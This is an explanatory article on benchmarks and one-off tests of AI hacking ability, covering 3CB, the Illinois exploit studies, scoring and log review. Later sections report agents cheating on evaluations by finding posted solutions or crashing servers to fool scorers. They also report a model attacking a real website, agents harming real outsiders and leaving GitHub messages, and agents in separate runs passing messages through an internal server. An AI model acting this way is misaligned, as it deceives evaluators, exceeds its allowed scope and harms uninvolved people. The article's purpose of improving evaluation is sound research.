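# Standardised benchmarks and one-off tests of AI hacking ability

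## What is a test of AI hacking ability, and what makes it standardised?

A test of AI hacking ability is an experiment in which an AI model tries to break into a computer system that the testers control. The testers set up the target, connect the model to it, state a goal such as reading a protected file, and record whether the model achieves it. AI companies, government institutes, security firms and universities run such tests, and the results inform decisions about releasing new models.

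Some tests of AI hacking ability are ad hoc, built for one study or one model with no provision for others to rerun them. A standardised benchmark is a fixed, versioned set of tasks with set rules for running and scoring, so testers can give different models the same test. Either kind of test can show that a model broke into a system, but comparing that model with a rival or a successor is much harder without a benchmark. How far a benchmark solves this problem is still in dispute.

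### How an intrusion unfolds

Breaking into a system is only one part of an attack. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods, called techniques, by their aims, called tactics.

An attacker usually begins by gathering information about the target (reconnaissance) and assembling whatever the operation will need. The attacker then enters the network (initial access), runs malicious code there, and tries to keep that access, gain higher-level permissions, and steal account names and passwords. From the first machine, the attacker works out what else is on the network and moves to other machines (lateral movement). Along the way, the attacker may disguise this activity as normal behaviour or break the tools that defenders rely on, while keeping a channel open to the compromised machines. Finally, the attacker collects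 data and carries it out of the network (exfiltration), or manipulates, interrupts or destroys the victim's systems. Real intrusions skip stages and return to earlier ones, so the catalogue is better read as a list of aims than as a fixed sequence.

The catalogue also changes, which can confuse anyone comparing older papers with newer ones. Papers from before April 2026 usually count 14 tactics for ordinary business systems. That month, MITRE split one of them, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to its *Updates* (2026). There are now 15 tactics and 222 techniques for these systems.

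Many of the stages depend on a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the system's makers did not intend. The CVE Program's *About CVE* describes a catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, with one record for each. People usually call each record a "CVE". A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that the target's owner has not yet patched. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the software's maker does not yet know about.

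A model tested on a publicly known flaw may work from the published description or recall the solution from its training data. A zero-day has not been disclosed, so the model has no solution to recall. *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark from Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, separates the two kinds of flaw for this reason. A zero-day can test discovery only once, because after disclosure it is a known flaw.

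### What the model does during a test

A language model on its own only produces text, so to attack anything it has to become an agent. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a system that uses tools, runs in a loop and determines for itself how to accomplish a task. (NAAIMES is an international network of government AI evaluators, with ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.) The scaffold is the prompts, tools and control code that turn a model into an agent. The harness is the testers' software, which sets up the target, passes the agent's commands to it, enforces the limits and records the run.

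*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) describes the loop between the harness and the model. The harness starts one or more containers, which are small isolated computing environments, and joins them into a network. It then sends the model a message explaining the problem. The model replies with some reasoning and a command, and the harness types the command into a simulated terminal and sends back the output. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or runs out of turns. The harness then resets everything so that the next attempt starts clean. In one task, the model has to search a very long record of previously typed commands for an administrator's password, log in with it, and read a secret string from a file.

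That string is the flag, and a puzzle of this sort is called a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge. The format comes from competitions between human hackers. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) lists the usual categories as attacks on websites, attacks on compiled programs, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), cryptography, forensics and miscellaneous. Testers like the format because it is easy to grade. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Ghanem (2025) explained that scoring only requires checking whether the model returned the right string. Challenges from public competitions also let testers compare models with people, since the organisers know how long the human players took.

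A CTF challenge mostly involves a single trick on one or a few machines. A cyber range is a larger, simulated network of several machines in which someone can attempt a whole attack. Ranges existed long before language models, and *Cyber Ranges*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents them as safe, legal places for people to practise and for companies to test products. Ghanem describes the ranges AISI wanted for AI as including different operating systems, networks where one machine cannot see all the others, defensive monitoring, and goals beyond finding a hidden string.

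AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, ending with the theft of data from a protected internal database. AISI estimated in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the whole attack would take a human about 20 hours.

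### What a standardised benchmark adds

*Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) reported that researchers typically built their own ad hoc scenarios and did not share them. Each report therefore had a different target and set-up, which made replication difficult and left no good way to judge how fast AI hacking was advancing. A standardised benchmark is meant to address these problems with fixed tasks, fixed conditions, automatic scoring, repeated runs, and some way for others to rerun or audit the work.

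Fixed tasks are one part of standardisation. The 3CB team published version 1.0 with 15 challenges, so anyone quoting a score can say which version it came from. NAAIMES recommends version numbers for this purpose, because a small repair to one task can shift results. But the difficulty of a task can change even when the task does not. FrontierCyber tests models against real, current software, and Irregular freezes the whole arrangement into dated snapshots. The company still warns against comparing one model's run in June with another's in September on the same snapshot, because the snapshot may have become easier in between. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trade-off in which tests against live systems stay current but give up the control that makes scores comparable. It suggests pairing a stable set of tasks with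 a changing one.

Conditions are the agent's tools, any hints, its initial access to the target, and how much time or money it may spend. A score depends partly on this budget. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* tested six models on 240 challenges and counted any attempt that cost more than three dollars in model fees as a failure. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for an attempt on its range, and found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, was still improving as it approached that limit. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, treats results as comparable only under matched settings and advises against ranking scores from one benchmark against scores from another.

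How strictly to match the settings is a matter of judgement. NAAIMES holds that the scoring should always be the same for every model, but is less strict about prompts. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, so a tester who wants to know what a model *can* do has to try to draw out its best performance, which evaluators call elicitation. The 3CB team took this approach, counting only the best-performing set-up for each model on each challenge. "The same conditions" can mean identical instructions or an equal effort to help each model succeed, and the two may produce different rankings.

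Automatic scoring means that no human judges the individual answers. This keeps the cost of scoring thousands of runs down and applies the same rule to every model. It is also crude, because an agent that completes nine tenths of the work without finding the flag scores the same as one that does nothing. A badly chosen rule can also reward the wrong thing. Abdelnabi and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a faulty testing program, crashes it, and gets credit for finding a flaw in the target because the scorer only checks for a crash. Irregular checks full solutions automatically but has experts interpret partial ones. Ghanem described specialists at AISI who pick a hard task and work with the model to see what it takes to complete it. These sessions can reveal things no automatic scorer would catch, but they produce an impression rather than a number.

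Tests need to be repeated because language models behave partly at random. The same agent may start the same task with a different command each time, and small early differences compound. The 3CB team ran every model on every challenge at least ten times for each variation of the prompt. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, and it became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three attempts. If three in ten is close to its true success rate, a study with a single attempt would have had about a 70 percent chance of reporting that the model could not do it. Even ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since by the usual statistical standards three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between roughly 11 and 60 percent.

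Access also matters. AISI developed *Inspect Cyber*, a free software package for building and running these tests, in response to the complaint that teams kept rewriting the same set-up code and that results were hard to reproduce and verify. Shared software lets outsiders repeat a run. If they can't repeat it, they may still be able to audit it, provided the testers keep full logs and the exact versions of the model and code, as NAAIMES advises.

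Making test tasks public, however, risks contamination, the presence of the tasks or their answers in a model's training data. Competitors often publish their solutions to CTF challenges online, and a model may have trained on them. To reduce this risk, the 3CB team released 11 of its challenges and held back four. Irregular keeps all of *CyScenarioBench* private, but already uses it on several frontier models. Irregular can therefore repeat the test, while nearly everyone else has no access and must trust that the tasks and scoring are as described. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* mentions the opposite case, a study that used a publicly available practice machine as its target but never released the software run around it.

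"Ad hoc" and "standardised" are best understood as two ends of a scale, and a test can be highly standardised on one of the five points and much less so on another. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### Task, ability and risk

A test result can support three different claims: that the model solved this task, that it has the ability being tested, and that it raises the risk of real attacks. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it, and much of the disagreement about AI hacking comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

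The easiest claim to establish is that a model solved a task, because it either returned the flag or did not. The remaining worry is whether the agent solved the task as intended or found a shortcut, such as a stray copy of the answer.

An ability is broader than any one task. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* defines a capability as applying security knowledge to achieve a certain goal, and notes that the same capability can look entirely different from one setting to another. For example, reconnaissance before an attack has little in common with reconnaissance from inside the victim's network. Any one task is a sample of this range, and usually a small one. The 15 challenges in 3CB represent a catalogue that then held 637 techniques and sub-techniques. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces a report that formally separates a model's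 accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second figure is an estimate and is more uncertain. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) also cites evidence from another benchmark, CAIBench, that success on isolated tasks does not reliably predict success in a complete operation, where skills must be combined.

Failures are just as easy to misread. Mythos Preview did not finish a second AISI range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result shows little about its skill with industrial systems. In the 3CB tests, OpenAI's o1 models scored poorly because safety filters stopped them from taking part, so their scores don't measure their hacking ability.

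Risk depends on many things that capability tests don't measure. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, argues that benchmarks give "cyber-capable" a working meaning but do not estimate the real-world risk from autonomous attacks. AISI concluded from tests on its own cyber range that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. But it cautioned that the range had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms, so the tests did not show whether the model could beat a well-defended organisation.

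Other parts of the question need other kinds of study. NAAIMES lists capability tests separately from studies of how well safeguards hold up against people trying to get round them, how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and how much it helps a human user compared with, say, an internet search. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that publicly available models had made difficult attack tasks possible for people without expertise, but it also cautions that tests of offence alone leave out any help AI gives defenders.

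## What did the early one-off tests find, and what did they leave unknown?

The earliest tests produced expert opinions more than scores. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it hired outside specialists to probe the model for dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the cybersecurity specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough to fit in its input, but was poor at building exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. OpenAI did not publish the hacking tasks they tried, the number of attempts or any score, and it cautioned that the red-teaming was not a comprehensive evaluation. The specialists also tested early, unfinished versions of the model, so their findings do not strictly apply to the released version.

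Happe and Cito (2023), in *Getting pwn'd by AI*, ran a test closer to a modern agent test. They used a short script to pass commands and output between GPT-3.5, GPT-4's weaker predecessor, and a Linux machine deliberately built with security holes. The model started as an ordinary user and had to gain full administrative control. Happe and Cito wrote that the script "was routinely able" to gain control. They gave no success rate, although they ran it tens of times and saw the choice of commands change from run to run.

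They published their code, and the practice machine was also public, so other people could repeat the test. The test's weakness was that language models kept taking the same easy routes through this machine, as Happe and Cito explain in a later review of the field, *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025). For their next study, they built a separate machine for each class of flaw.

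One team tested whether a model could take over a badly configured practice machine, and the other tested whether a model could write an exploit for a flaw in someone's source code. Neither team tried the other's task, so the two reports don't show that the weaker model did better, though someone reading them side by side might think so.

### Fifteen purpose-built websites

In February 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, which attracted much more attention. They set up 15 vulnerabilities on websites sealed off from the internet. Some could be exploited with a simple database attack, while others required the agent to chain two techniques. The agent had a web browser, a command line, a tool for running Python code, and six public documents about attacking websites. Nobody told it which vulnerability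 to look for. It had five attempts of ten minutes each, and the researchers counted a website as hacked if any attempt worked.

GPT-4 hacked 11 of the 15, or 73.3 percent, though only 42.7 percent of its individual attempts succeeded. GPT-3.5 hacked one, and eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, hacked none. Fang and colleagues defended the best-of-five rule by arguing that an attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable if the attacker can keep retrying unnoticed, but less so if the first failure would raise an alarm.

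To test how much the agent's set-up contributed, they also removed the six documents and replaced the detailed prompt with a plainer one. GPT-4's score fell from 73 percent to 13 percent. So most of the result depended on the documents and the detailed prompt, neither of which the group published.

Finally, the researchers tested the agent on about 50 real websites, chosen because they looked old and poorly maintained. It found one vulnerability, on a site that held no personal information. This result isn't directly comparable with the agent's 11 in 15 on the test websites, because every test website had a flaw to find and nobody knows how many of the real ones did.

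In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) objected that readers knew almost nothing about the test websites, including how complicated they were and what language they were written in. He added that conventional tools such as sqlmap and Burp had long been able to find and exploit the same kinds of flaw by trying many inputs. The group had not run these tools on its websites, so there was no way to tell whether GPT-4 gave an attacker anything new. His criticism seems right. The experiment showed that a language model could find and exploit the flaws, but not whether anyone would want to use one for this.

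### Fifteen known vulnerabilities

Two months later, most of the same group moved from testing on websites they had built to testing on real software. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested an agent on known but unpatched flaws. Defenders have traditionally had some time to patch such flaws before attackers work out an exploit. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit. An agent that could work out an exploit in minutes would leave defenders much less time to patch.

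The group drew its flaws from the CVE catalogue and from highly cited academic papers. It kept only flaws in open-source software, because outsiders usually cannot rebuild the vulnerable version of a commercial product. It also dropped any flaw it could not reproduce, for example because the software would no longer run or the CVE entry was too vague. This left 14 flaws from the catalogue, two of which share a CVE number, and one from a 2017 paper. Most were in web software. Eight were rated high or critical in severity, and 11 had become public after GPT-4's training data cut-off.

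The paper does not give the number of flaws that the group considered and rejected. A vague CVE entry makes a flaw harder for researchers to reproduce and harder for an agent that has to work from that entry. Dropping such cases probably left the group with an easier set than a random draw from the catalogue.

The agent was simple, at 91 lines of code. It could operate a web browser, use a command line, create and edit files, run code, and search the web. Its 1,056-token prompt encouraged it to be creative, keep going, and try different approaches. It could also read the CVE description of the flaw it was meant to exploit.

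For each flaw, the agent again had five attempts, and the researchers judged by hand whether it had succeeded. In the February study, they set a goal for each website, such as stealing private user information. The April paper lists no such goals, so a reader cannot tell how much damage an attack had to do to count as a success.

GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once in five attempts, or 86.7 percent (rounded to 87 in the abstract), which is the figure most people remember. Its success rate per attempt was 40 percent, or 30 successes in 75 runs. The first figure is higher because an agent that succeeds on 40 percent of its attempts will usually succeed at least once in five. Fang and colleagues attributed the two failures to problems that had little to do with security. The agent could not navigate one application's menus, and the detailed description of the other flaw was in Chinese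 while the prompt was in English.

When the researchers then removed the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited one flaw out of 15, or 7 percent. It identified the right vulnerability in five cases but could exploit only one of them. The researchers concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it. They also reported that GPT-4 identified 55.6 percent of the flaws newer than its training data, but there were 11 such flaws, and no whole number out of 11 comes to 55.6 percent. Five out of nine does, so someone may have used the wrong total, though outsiders cannot check without the raw results.

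GPT-3.5 and the eight open-weight models scored zero even with the description. Two widely used security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, also scored zero, but the group could not run them on several of the flaws, which were of a kind these tools do not handle. The group suggested that GPT-4's lead might point to an "emergent capability", one that appears fairly suddenly as models improve, but said this needed more investigation.

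Scores of zero are weak evidence for that idea. A model can score zero because it lacks hacking knowledge or because it cannot issue commands in the form its tools require. The group noticed that the other models handled tools badly. Kade Heckel's thesis, *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, attributes the failures of early open-weight models more to tool use and formatting than to missing security knowledge. The gap also closed quickly. In Heckel's tests in the summer of 2024, the new open-weight model Mistral Large 2 gained access to practice machines in 15 of 27 attempts, compared with 17 of 27 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

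### Did the agent reason or retrieve?

Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, focused on the search tool. He found ready-made public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws. The US government's vulnerability database linked to each of them, and most were only a few lines long. The group had stressed that most of the flaws were newer than GPT-4's training data, which stops the model from remembering an answer, but an agent with a search engine could still look one up.

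Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 had acted as an "intelligent scanner and crawler", joining together code that other people had written. But he could not prove it, because the group had not released its prompt and agent code or the output of its runs. The trade publication The Stack showed the paper to a second expert, Alex Bazhaniuk of the security firm Eclypsium, who said it contained "no real evidence". The lead author did not reply to The Stack's message. The Stack also wrongly attributed to the April paper a sentence from the February abstract, which states that the agent does not need to know the vulnerability beforehand, whereas the April results suggested that it does.

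The group's most striking comparison, the fall from 87 to 7 percent, would be expected whether GPT-4 was reasoning its way to exploits or copying them. If it could work out an exploit once it knew about the flaw, it would do worse without that knowledge. If it was copying exploits, it would also do worse, because it wouldn't know what to search for.

GPT-4 exploited only one of the five flaws it identified unaided, so the CVE description must have helped by providing more than the flaw's identity, whether technical detail or a name to type into a search engine. But copying public exploits does not explain all of GPT-4's successes. It exploited 13 flaws with the description, and Rohlf found public exploits for only 11, so at least two successes were against flaws for which he had found nothing to copy. He may have missed some exploits, and one of the 15 flaws was the attack from the 2017 paper,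 which GPT-4 could have seen in training.

Rohlf also ran a small experiment in which he gave GPT-4 a CVE description without web access. The model failed because the description left out a technical detail that the public exploits included. This supports his view only slightly, because he reports just one vulnerability and does not mention giving the model a live target, where an agent might have found the missing detail by exploring.

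The original group could easily have run a better experiment by switching off the search tool and repeating the test. Failing that, it could have published a list of the web pages the agent opened.

Fang and colleagues showed their findings to OpenAI before publication, and OpenAI asked them not to release the prompts to the public. They agreed, offered to supply the prompts on request, and argued that security work often leaves out specific details for ethical reasons. Rohlf answered that the exploits were already public, that people should assume attackers have similar tools, and that secrecy mostly keeps information from defenders.

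Rohlf has the stronger argument, mainly because the ethical argument applies to so little of what was missing. A well-written prompt might conceivably help a criminal, so there was some case for sharing it only with people who asked. But it would have taken the records of the runs to settle the dispute, and the offer did not mention them. A list of visited pages, most of them public advisories, would have given attackers almost no help.

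Fang and colleagues showed that a cheap, simple agent with web access could often break into software with a known, unpatched flaw, at least when that flaw was well documented. This matters in practice because real attackers also have web access. As Rohlf demonstrated, they did not show that GPT-4 could work out exploits for itself, but the "can not" in his title goes further than his evidence.

For defenders, the difference is mostly in how soon an attack could come. An agent that writes its own exploits could attack soon after a flaw becomes public, while one that copies exploits can't attack until somebody has published one.

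Rohlf's wider claim, that there was little evidence of language models exploiting complex or novel flaws, is now out of date. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* cites several benchmarks on which leading models find vulnerabilities in real code and build exploits for them. On one of these, *ExploitGym*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the test cases. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes a test that answers both of Rohlf's complaints. Heelan gave two agents a zero-day in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript code. No public exploit existed, so the agents had to develop their own by reading the source code and experimenting. He then published his code and the raw data. His test was also a one-off, so researchers who run such tests don't have to keep their evidence private. These later results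 don't show what GPT-4 was doing in April 2024, and that will probably remain unknown without the records of those runs.

### What other researchers could not use

Google DeepMind tested its own models at about the same time as Fang and colleagues and got much worse results. Fang and colleagues guessed that the prompt explained the difference, but wrote that it was hard to be sure because DeepMind had not released the details of its agent.

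This was normal for the period. In *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, Heckel complained of unshared, custom-built scenarios, including those used for AutoAttacker, an early system for automating attacks, and for the hacking trials in Meta's *CyberSecEval 3*. Happe and Cito reviewed 19 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found only one publicly available set of targets among those that researchers had built themselves. (Their table marks several more as released, so the exact count depends on what one calls self-built.) They also distinguish between the two Illinois studies. The April paper gave CVE numbers, so a determined reader could rebuild the targets but not the agent, while the February paper named only broad types of flaw, so a reader could rebuild neither.

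The tests were also small. Half of the test sets in the review had 15 tasks or fewer, and a typical study ran each model about five times. With 15 tasks, one extra success raises the score by almost seven percentage points, so a difference of that size can easily be luck.

Few researchers controlled how much help the agent received. The search tool in the April study is the clearest example. In June 2024 the Illinois group published a follow-up about teams of agents that attack "zero-day" flaws, and Schneier's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* reproduces its abstract. The group used "zero-day" to mean flaws that the agent did not know about in advance. The flaws were in the CVE catalogue, so they were not zero-days in the usual sense. Heckel notes that the agents could again search the web and that the code was again private.

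Giving a model too little help can make a test just as misleading. Heckel reports that Meta concluded from an earlier version of its *CyberSecEval* tests that its Llama 3 models added no real risk in vulnerability research. Google's Project Naptime then gave models proper tools for examining a running program, and scores on the same tests rose drastically. Meta's result was therefore partly due to its choice of tools. In this case outsiders could discover this because Meta had published the tests.

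It was also unclear how much of hacking the tests covered. Researchers often labelled their tasks with categories from a list such as ATT&CK, but Happe and Cito found no paper that showed how much of the field its tasks represented. Nearly all the tests involved attacking one machine at a time. The Illinois group dismissed earlier tests as "toy problems" and presented the software flaws it tested as more realistic, without defining the term. Happe and Cito point out that some of the benchmarks people call toys are partly based on real CVEs.

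There was also little to compare the scores with. Gregory (2024), writing for IBM about the April paper, wondered how a human professional would have done on the same tasks, which nobody had tested. The researchers had estimated that an expert would need 30 minutes per flaw at $50 an hour, and so concluded that the agent, at $8.80 per successful exploit, was 2.8 times cheaper. Only one study in Happe and Cito's table, one of their own, has a human baseline.

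These tests also didn't provide a baseline for the next model. Of the 19 papers in the review, only one relied entirely on existing test sets. In early 2023, OpenAI's specialists thought GPT-4 was poor at building exploits. A year later, a newer version of GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of a set of real flaws. The model may have improved, the tools and hints may have helped it, or the second set of tasks may have been easier. Someone would have to give the old tasks to the new model to find out, and OpenAI never published them. A tester could have run a later model on the April test, but would have had to rebuild the 15 targets, write new agent code and decide again what counted as a success. Any of those changes could then have explained a higher score.

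## How does a repeatable cyber evaluation work, step by step?

In a repeatable evaluation, the original testers put the targets, the agent code and the rule for success into files a computer can run. Rerunning the test then mostly means downloading the files and specifying a different model.

*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, which Andrey Anurin and four co-authors published in October 2024, is a good worked example because outsiders can inspect most of it. Its 15 challenges cover the 14 tactics that ATT&CK then contained, although the paper lists only 13, apparently because it puts a code-signing challenge under the wrong tactic. The team wrote every challenge from scratch, so that the solutions could not have been in any model's training data, and tested 14 models.

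### Building the target

Each 3CB challenge starts as a single configuration file that describes the machines to build, the files to place on them, the scripts to run at the start, the maximum number of turns, and one or more prompts for the agent. For each public challenge, readers have the target itself and every hint the agent received, whereas readers of the University of Illinois studies had at most a list of CVE numbers.

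A complete file can still describe a task that nobody can solve. The contribution rules for *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* therefore require contributors to complete their own challenge by hand before submitting it. A task can still break later if the software it depends on changes. AISI's *Configuration Validation* describes a change to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, which made many existing evaluations impossible. An agent scores zero on a broken task, just as it would if it lacked the skill to solve a working one. AISI recommends storing a solution script with each task and regularly running it through the normal scoring to find broken tasks before spending money on testing models.

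The harness reads the file and builds the target out of containers. In the lateral-movement challenge, for example, one container is the agent's own machine and another is a remote server that holds a file the agent has to read. The agent's terminal connects only to its own machine, so the agent has to reach the server over the simulated network. Testers who build from the same recipe get nearly the same target.

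The containers should also keep the attack away from other people's computers, but only if someone configures the network correctly. OpenAI (2026) describes CTF tests in which Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one test, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and the model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

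### The prompt and the command loop

Once the target is running, the harness sends the opening instruction. In one 3CB run, published in full, GPT-4o had to extract a flag from a program that asks for a password. The prompt cast GPT-4o as a security expert, gave the format of the flag, and asked for brief reasoning followed by one command at a time. The prompt also named the program that contained the flag and noted that a debugger, a tool for examining programs as they run, was already open. Readers can see this fair amount of help and take it into account, which they can't do with the private prompts in the Illinois studies.

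GPT-4o listed the program's functions, ran the program up to a stopping point, and read its instructions. It found that the program compared the user's input with a stored password and printed a message if the two matched. It then looked up that message, which contained the flag, without ever working out the password. The whole run took six commands.

The harness translates between the model's text and the terminal. Because a model produces free text, it has to mark its commands in an agreed format, and in 3CB the choice of format alone changed some models' success rates considerably. The simulated terminal lets the agent page through long output or interrupt a program that has stopped responding, as a person could. When a command produces too much output, the agent sees part of it and a note that the rest is not shown.

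The challenge of finding a password in a long record of old commands shows how much can depend on such details. The 3CB team expected it to be very easy, since the password is there in plain text. But only GPT-4o completed it, and the completion rate was 3 percent. The team later listed it among the four most difficult challenges, which it held back.

The team tentatively suggests that the other commands in the record distracted the models. The terminal may also have contributed, since an agent that printed the entire record would have seen only part of it. Either way, the low score probably reflects trouble searching through clutter more than a lack of knowledge about attacks. The result also suggests that testers should not rate the difficulty of tasks by intuition, because what is easy for a security expert may not be easy for a model.

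### When to stop

A stuck agent can keep issuing commands indefinitely, so the harness needs a limit. The 3CB task file sets a maximum number of turns, and the project's guidelines suggest that a model about as capable as GPT-4 should be able to finish a challenge in roughly 20 turns. A later version of the benchmark stops each attempt after ten minutes by default. Other testers limit how many tokens an attempt can use or how much it can cost.

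Many one-off tests had limits too, but a benchmark writes them down and applies them to every model. A limit that was generous for one generation of models may be too tight for the next. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance on AISI's ranges rose with the amount of computation and did not plateau. A failure therefore only shows that the agent did not finish within the limit.

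Testers' budgets also limit how many runs they can do. A full pass through 3CB cost about $500, and the team could not afford enough extra runs to find prompts that OpenAI's o1 models would reliably accept.

### Checking the flag

When the agent produces an answer, the harness compares it with the correct flag. This replaces the manual judging used in the April 2024 study.

Getting a flag can require more than finding a string in a file. In 3CB's data-theft challenge, the flag is a short code calculated from the contents of a large file, so the agent needs the entire file to produce it. In the website-defacement challenge, a hidden program provides the flag once the site has changed in the required way.

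Guessing is not a serious problem. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body within NIST, searched its records of models attempting Cybench, a benchmark of 40 challenges from past competitions. It found that all 14 models had tried to guess a flag at least once, but no guess had worked.

A correct flag does not show how the agent got it. CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge by finding a published solution online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did the same. Agents also found a solution accidentally left in a configuration file. Contamination usually means that a model saw the answer in training, but these agents found it during the test. Writing new challenges, as the 3CB team did, prevents agents from finding solutions online until somebody publishes them, but it does not prevent solutions from being left in files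 by accident.

Scorers that check for an effect instead of a string can also record false successes. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit specific known vulnerabilities, and its scorer checks the target for a result such as the server going down. In one of CAISI's runs, GPT-4o overwhelmed the server with data instead of exploiting the vulnerability, and the scorer recorded a success.

### Reading the log

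The harness saves the messages, commands and output from each run. 3CB stored its runs in a database and published them on a public website, so outsiders can look up the kind of evidence that was missing from the dispute over the April 2024 study.

Logs can also reveal small errors in a challenge's description that the score does not show. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* describes the password program as "symbol-stripped", meaning that its makers had removed the labels that help people analyse it. But in the published log, the debugger still lists the program's own functions by name, so the challenge was a little easier than described.

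Someone has to read the many logs these runs produce. CAISI considers manual review of every run too slow and warns that spot checks can miss rare cheating. It instead gives each log to several language models, along with a list of known tricks and the intended solution (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). The models score the log for signs of cheating, and people then checked the successful cases that CAISI reported.

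AISI reviews logs by hand for the results it publishes, and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them. But when it ran an automated monitor over its cyber tests in 2026, it found that every model it examined had sometimes tried to cheat. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking machines that were not part of the task. Asking the models about it afterwards was not much use, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats its counts as minimums.

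Failed runs need the same attention. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and faulty tool use in saved runs. Both can make a model look less able than it is, and a table of scores would show them as ordinary failures.

### Starting again

After each attempt, the 3CB harness resets the environment. Without this step, the second agent might find a server that the first had already broken into or damaged beyond use. The attempts would no longer be independent, and a success rate calculated from them would mean very little. Automatic resets make it practical to collect hundreds of comparable attempts routinely.

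A reset restores only the systems that the harness built. In July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts on two cyber ranges with internet access switched on so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in ten of these runs an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a website for sharing code, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. Rebuilding the ranges could not remove the messages and accounts or undo the actions against outsiders.

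Agents can also share information between runs when evaluators did not intend to give them internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents in supposedly separate runs that used an internal server for software packages as a message board. They shared discoveries and continued each other's work, so a success in one run could depend on work done in many others.

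AISI attributes some of the behaviour in its own incident to badly configured prompts, which led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. It now plans to justify internet access for each test, watch runs as they happen, and check more carefully that tasks can be solved by the intended route. Broken tasks used to mainly produce wrong scores, but with recent models they can also be a safety problem.

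### What 3CB found

For its main scores, 3CB uses the best-performing set-up for each pairing of model and challenge. Each pairing had between 10 and 228 runs, with a median of 20.

GPT-4o averaged a 73 percent success rate, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model 69 percent, and the smaller Qwen 2 47 percent. Llama and Qwen are open-weight models, so these results fit with how quickly such models caught up in Heckel's tests. The paper ranks Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, but the team has published two averages for it, 59 and 75 percent, and only the second would put it ahead of GPT-4o.

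The team also used a much more generous measure, which counted a model as capable of a challenge if it succeeded in any attempt with any prompt. *LLM agents security duality* lists both results for GPT-4o, whose 73 percent success rate becomes 15 out of 15 under the generous measure. One of those 15, a challenge about running commands on a remote machine, had only one success in all of the team's trials.

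If one success earns a model the label "capable", two equally able models could get different labels because one had more attempts. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which evaluators call pass@k. A model with a true success rate of 3 percent has a 26 percent chance of being labelled "capable" after ten attempts and a 46 percent chance after twenty. After 228 attempts, it is almost certain to get the label.

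The team defends this approach by arguing that a determined attacker with plenty of computing power would probably find better prompts than the researchers did, so one success is a lower bound on what the model can do. The approach makes sense for deciding whether a model could ever carry out a certain kind of attack. It is much less suitable for ranking models, unless they all had the same number of attempts, and it treats a task that a model completes 3 percent of the time like one it completes every time.

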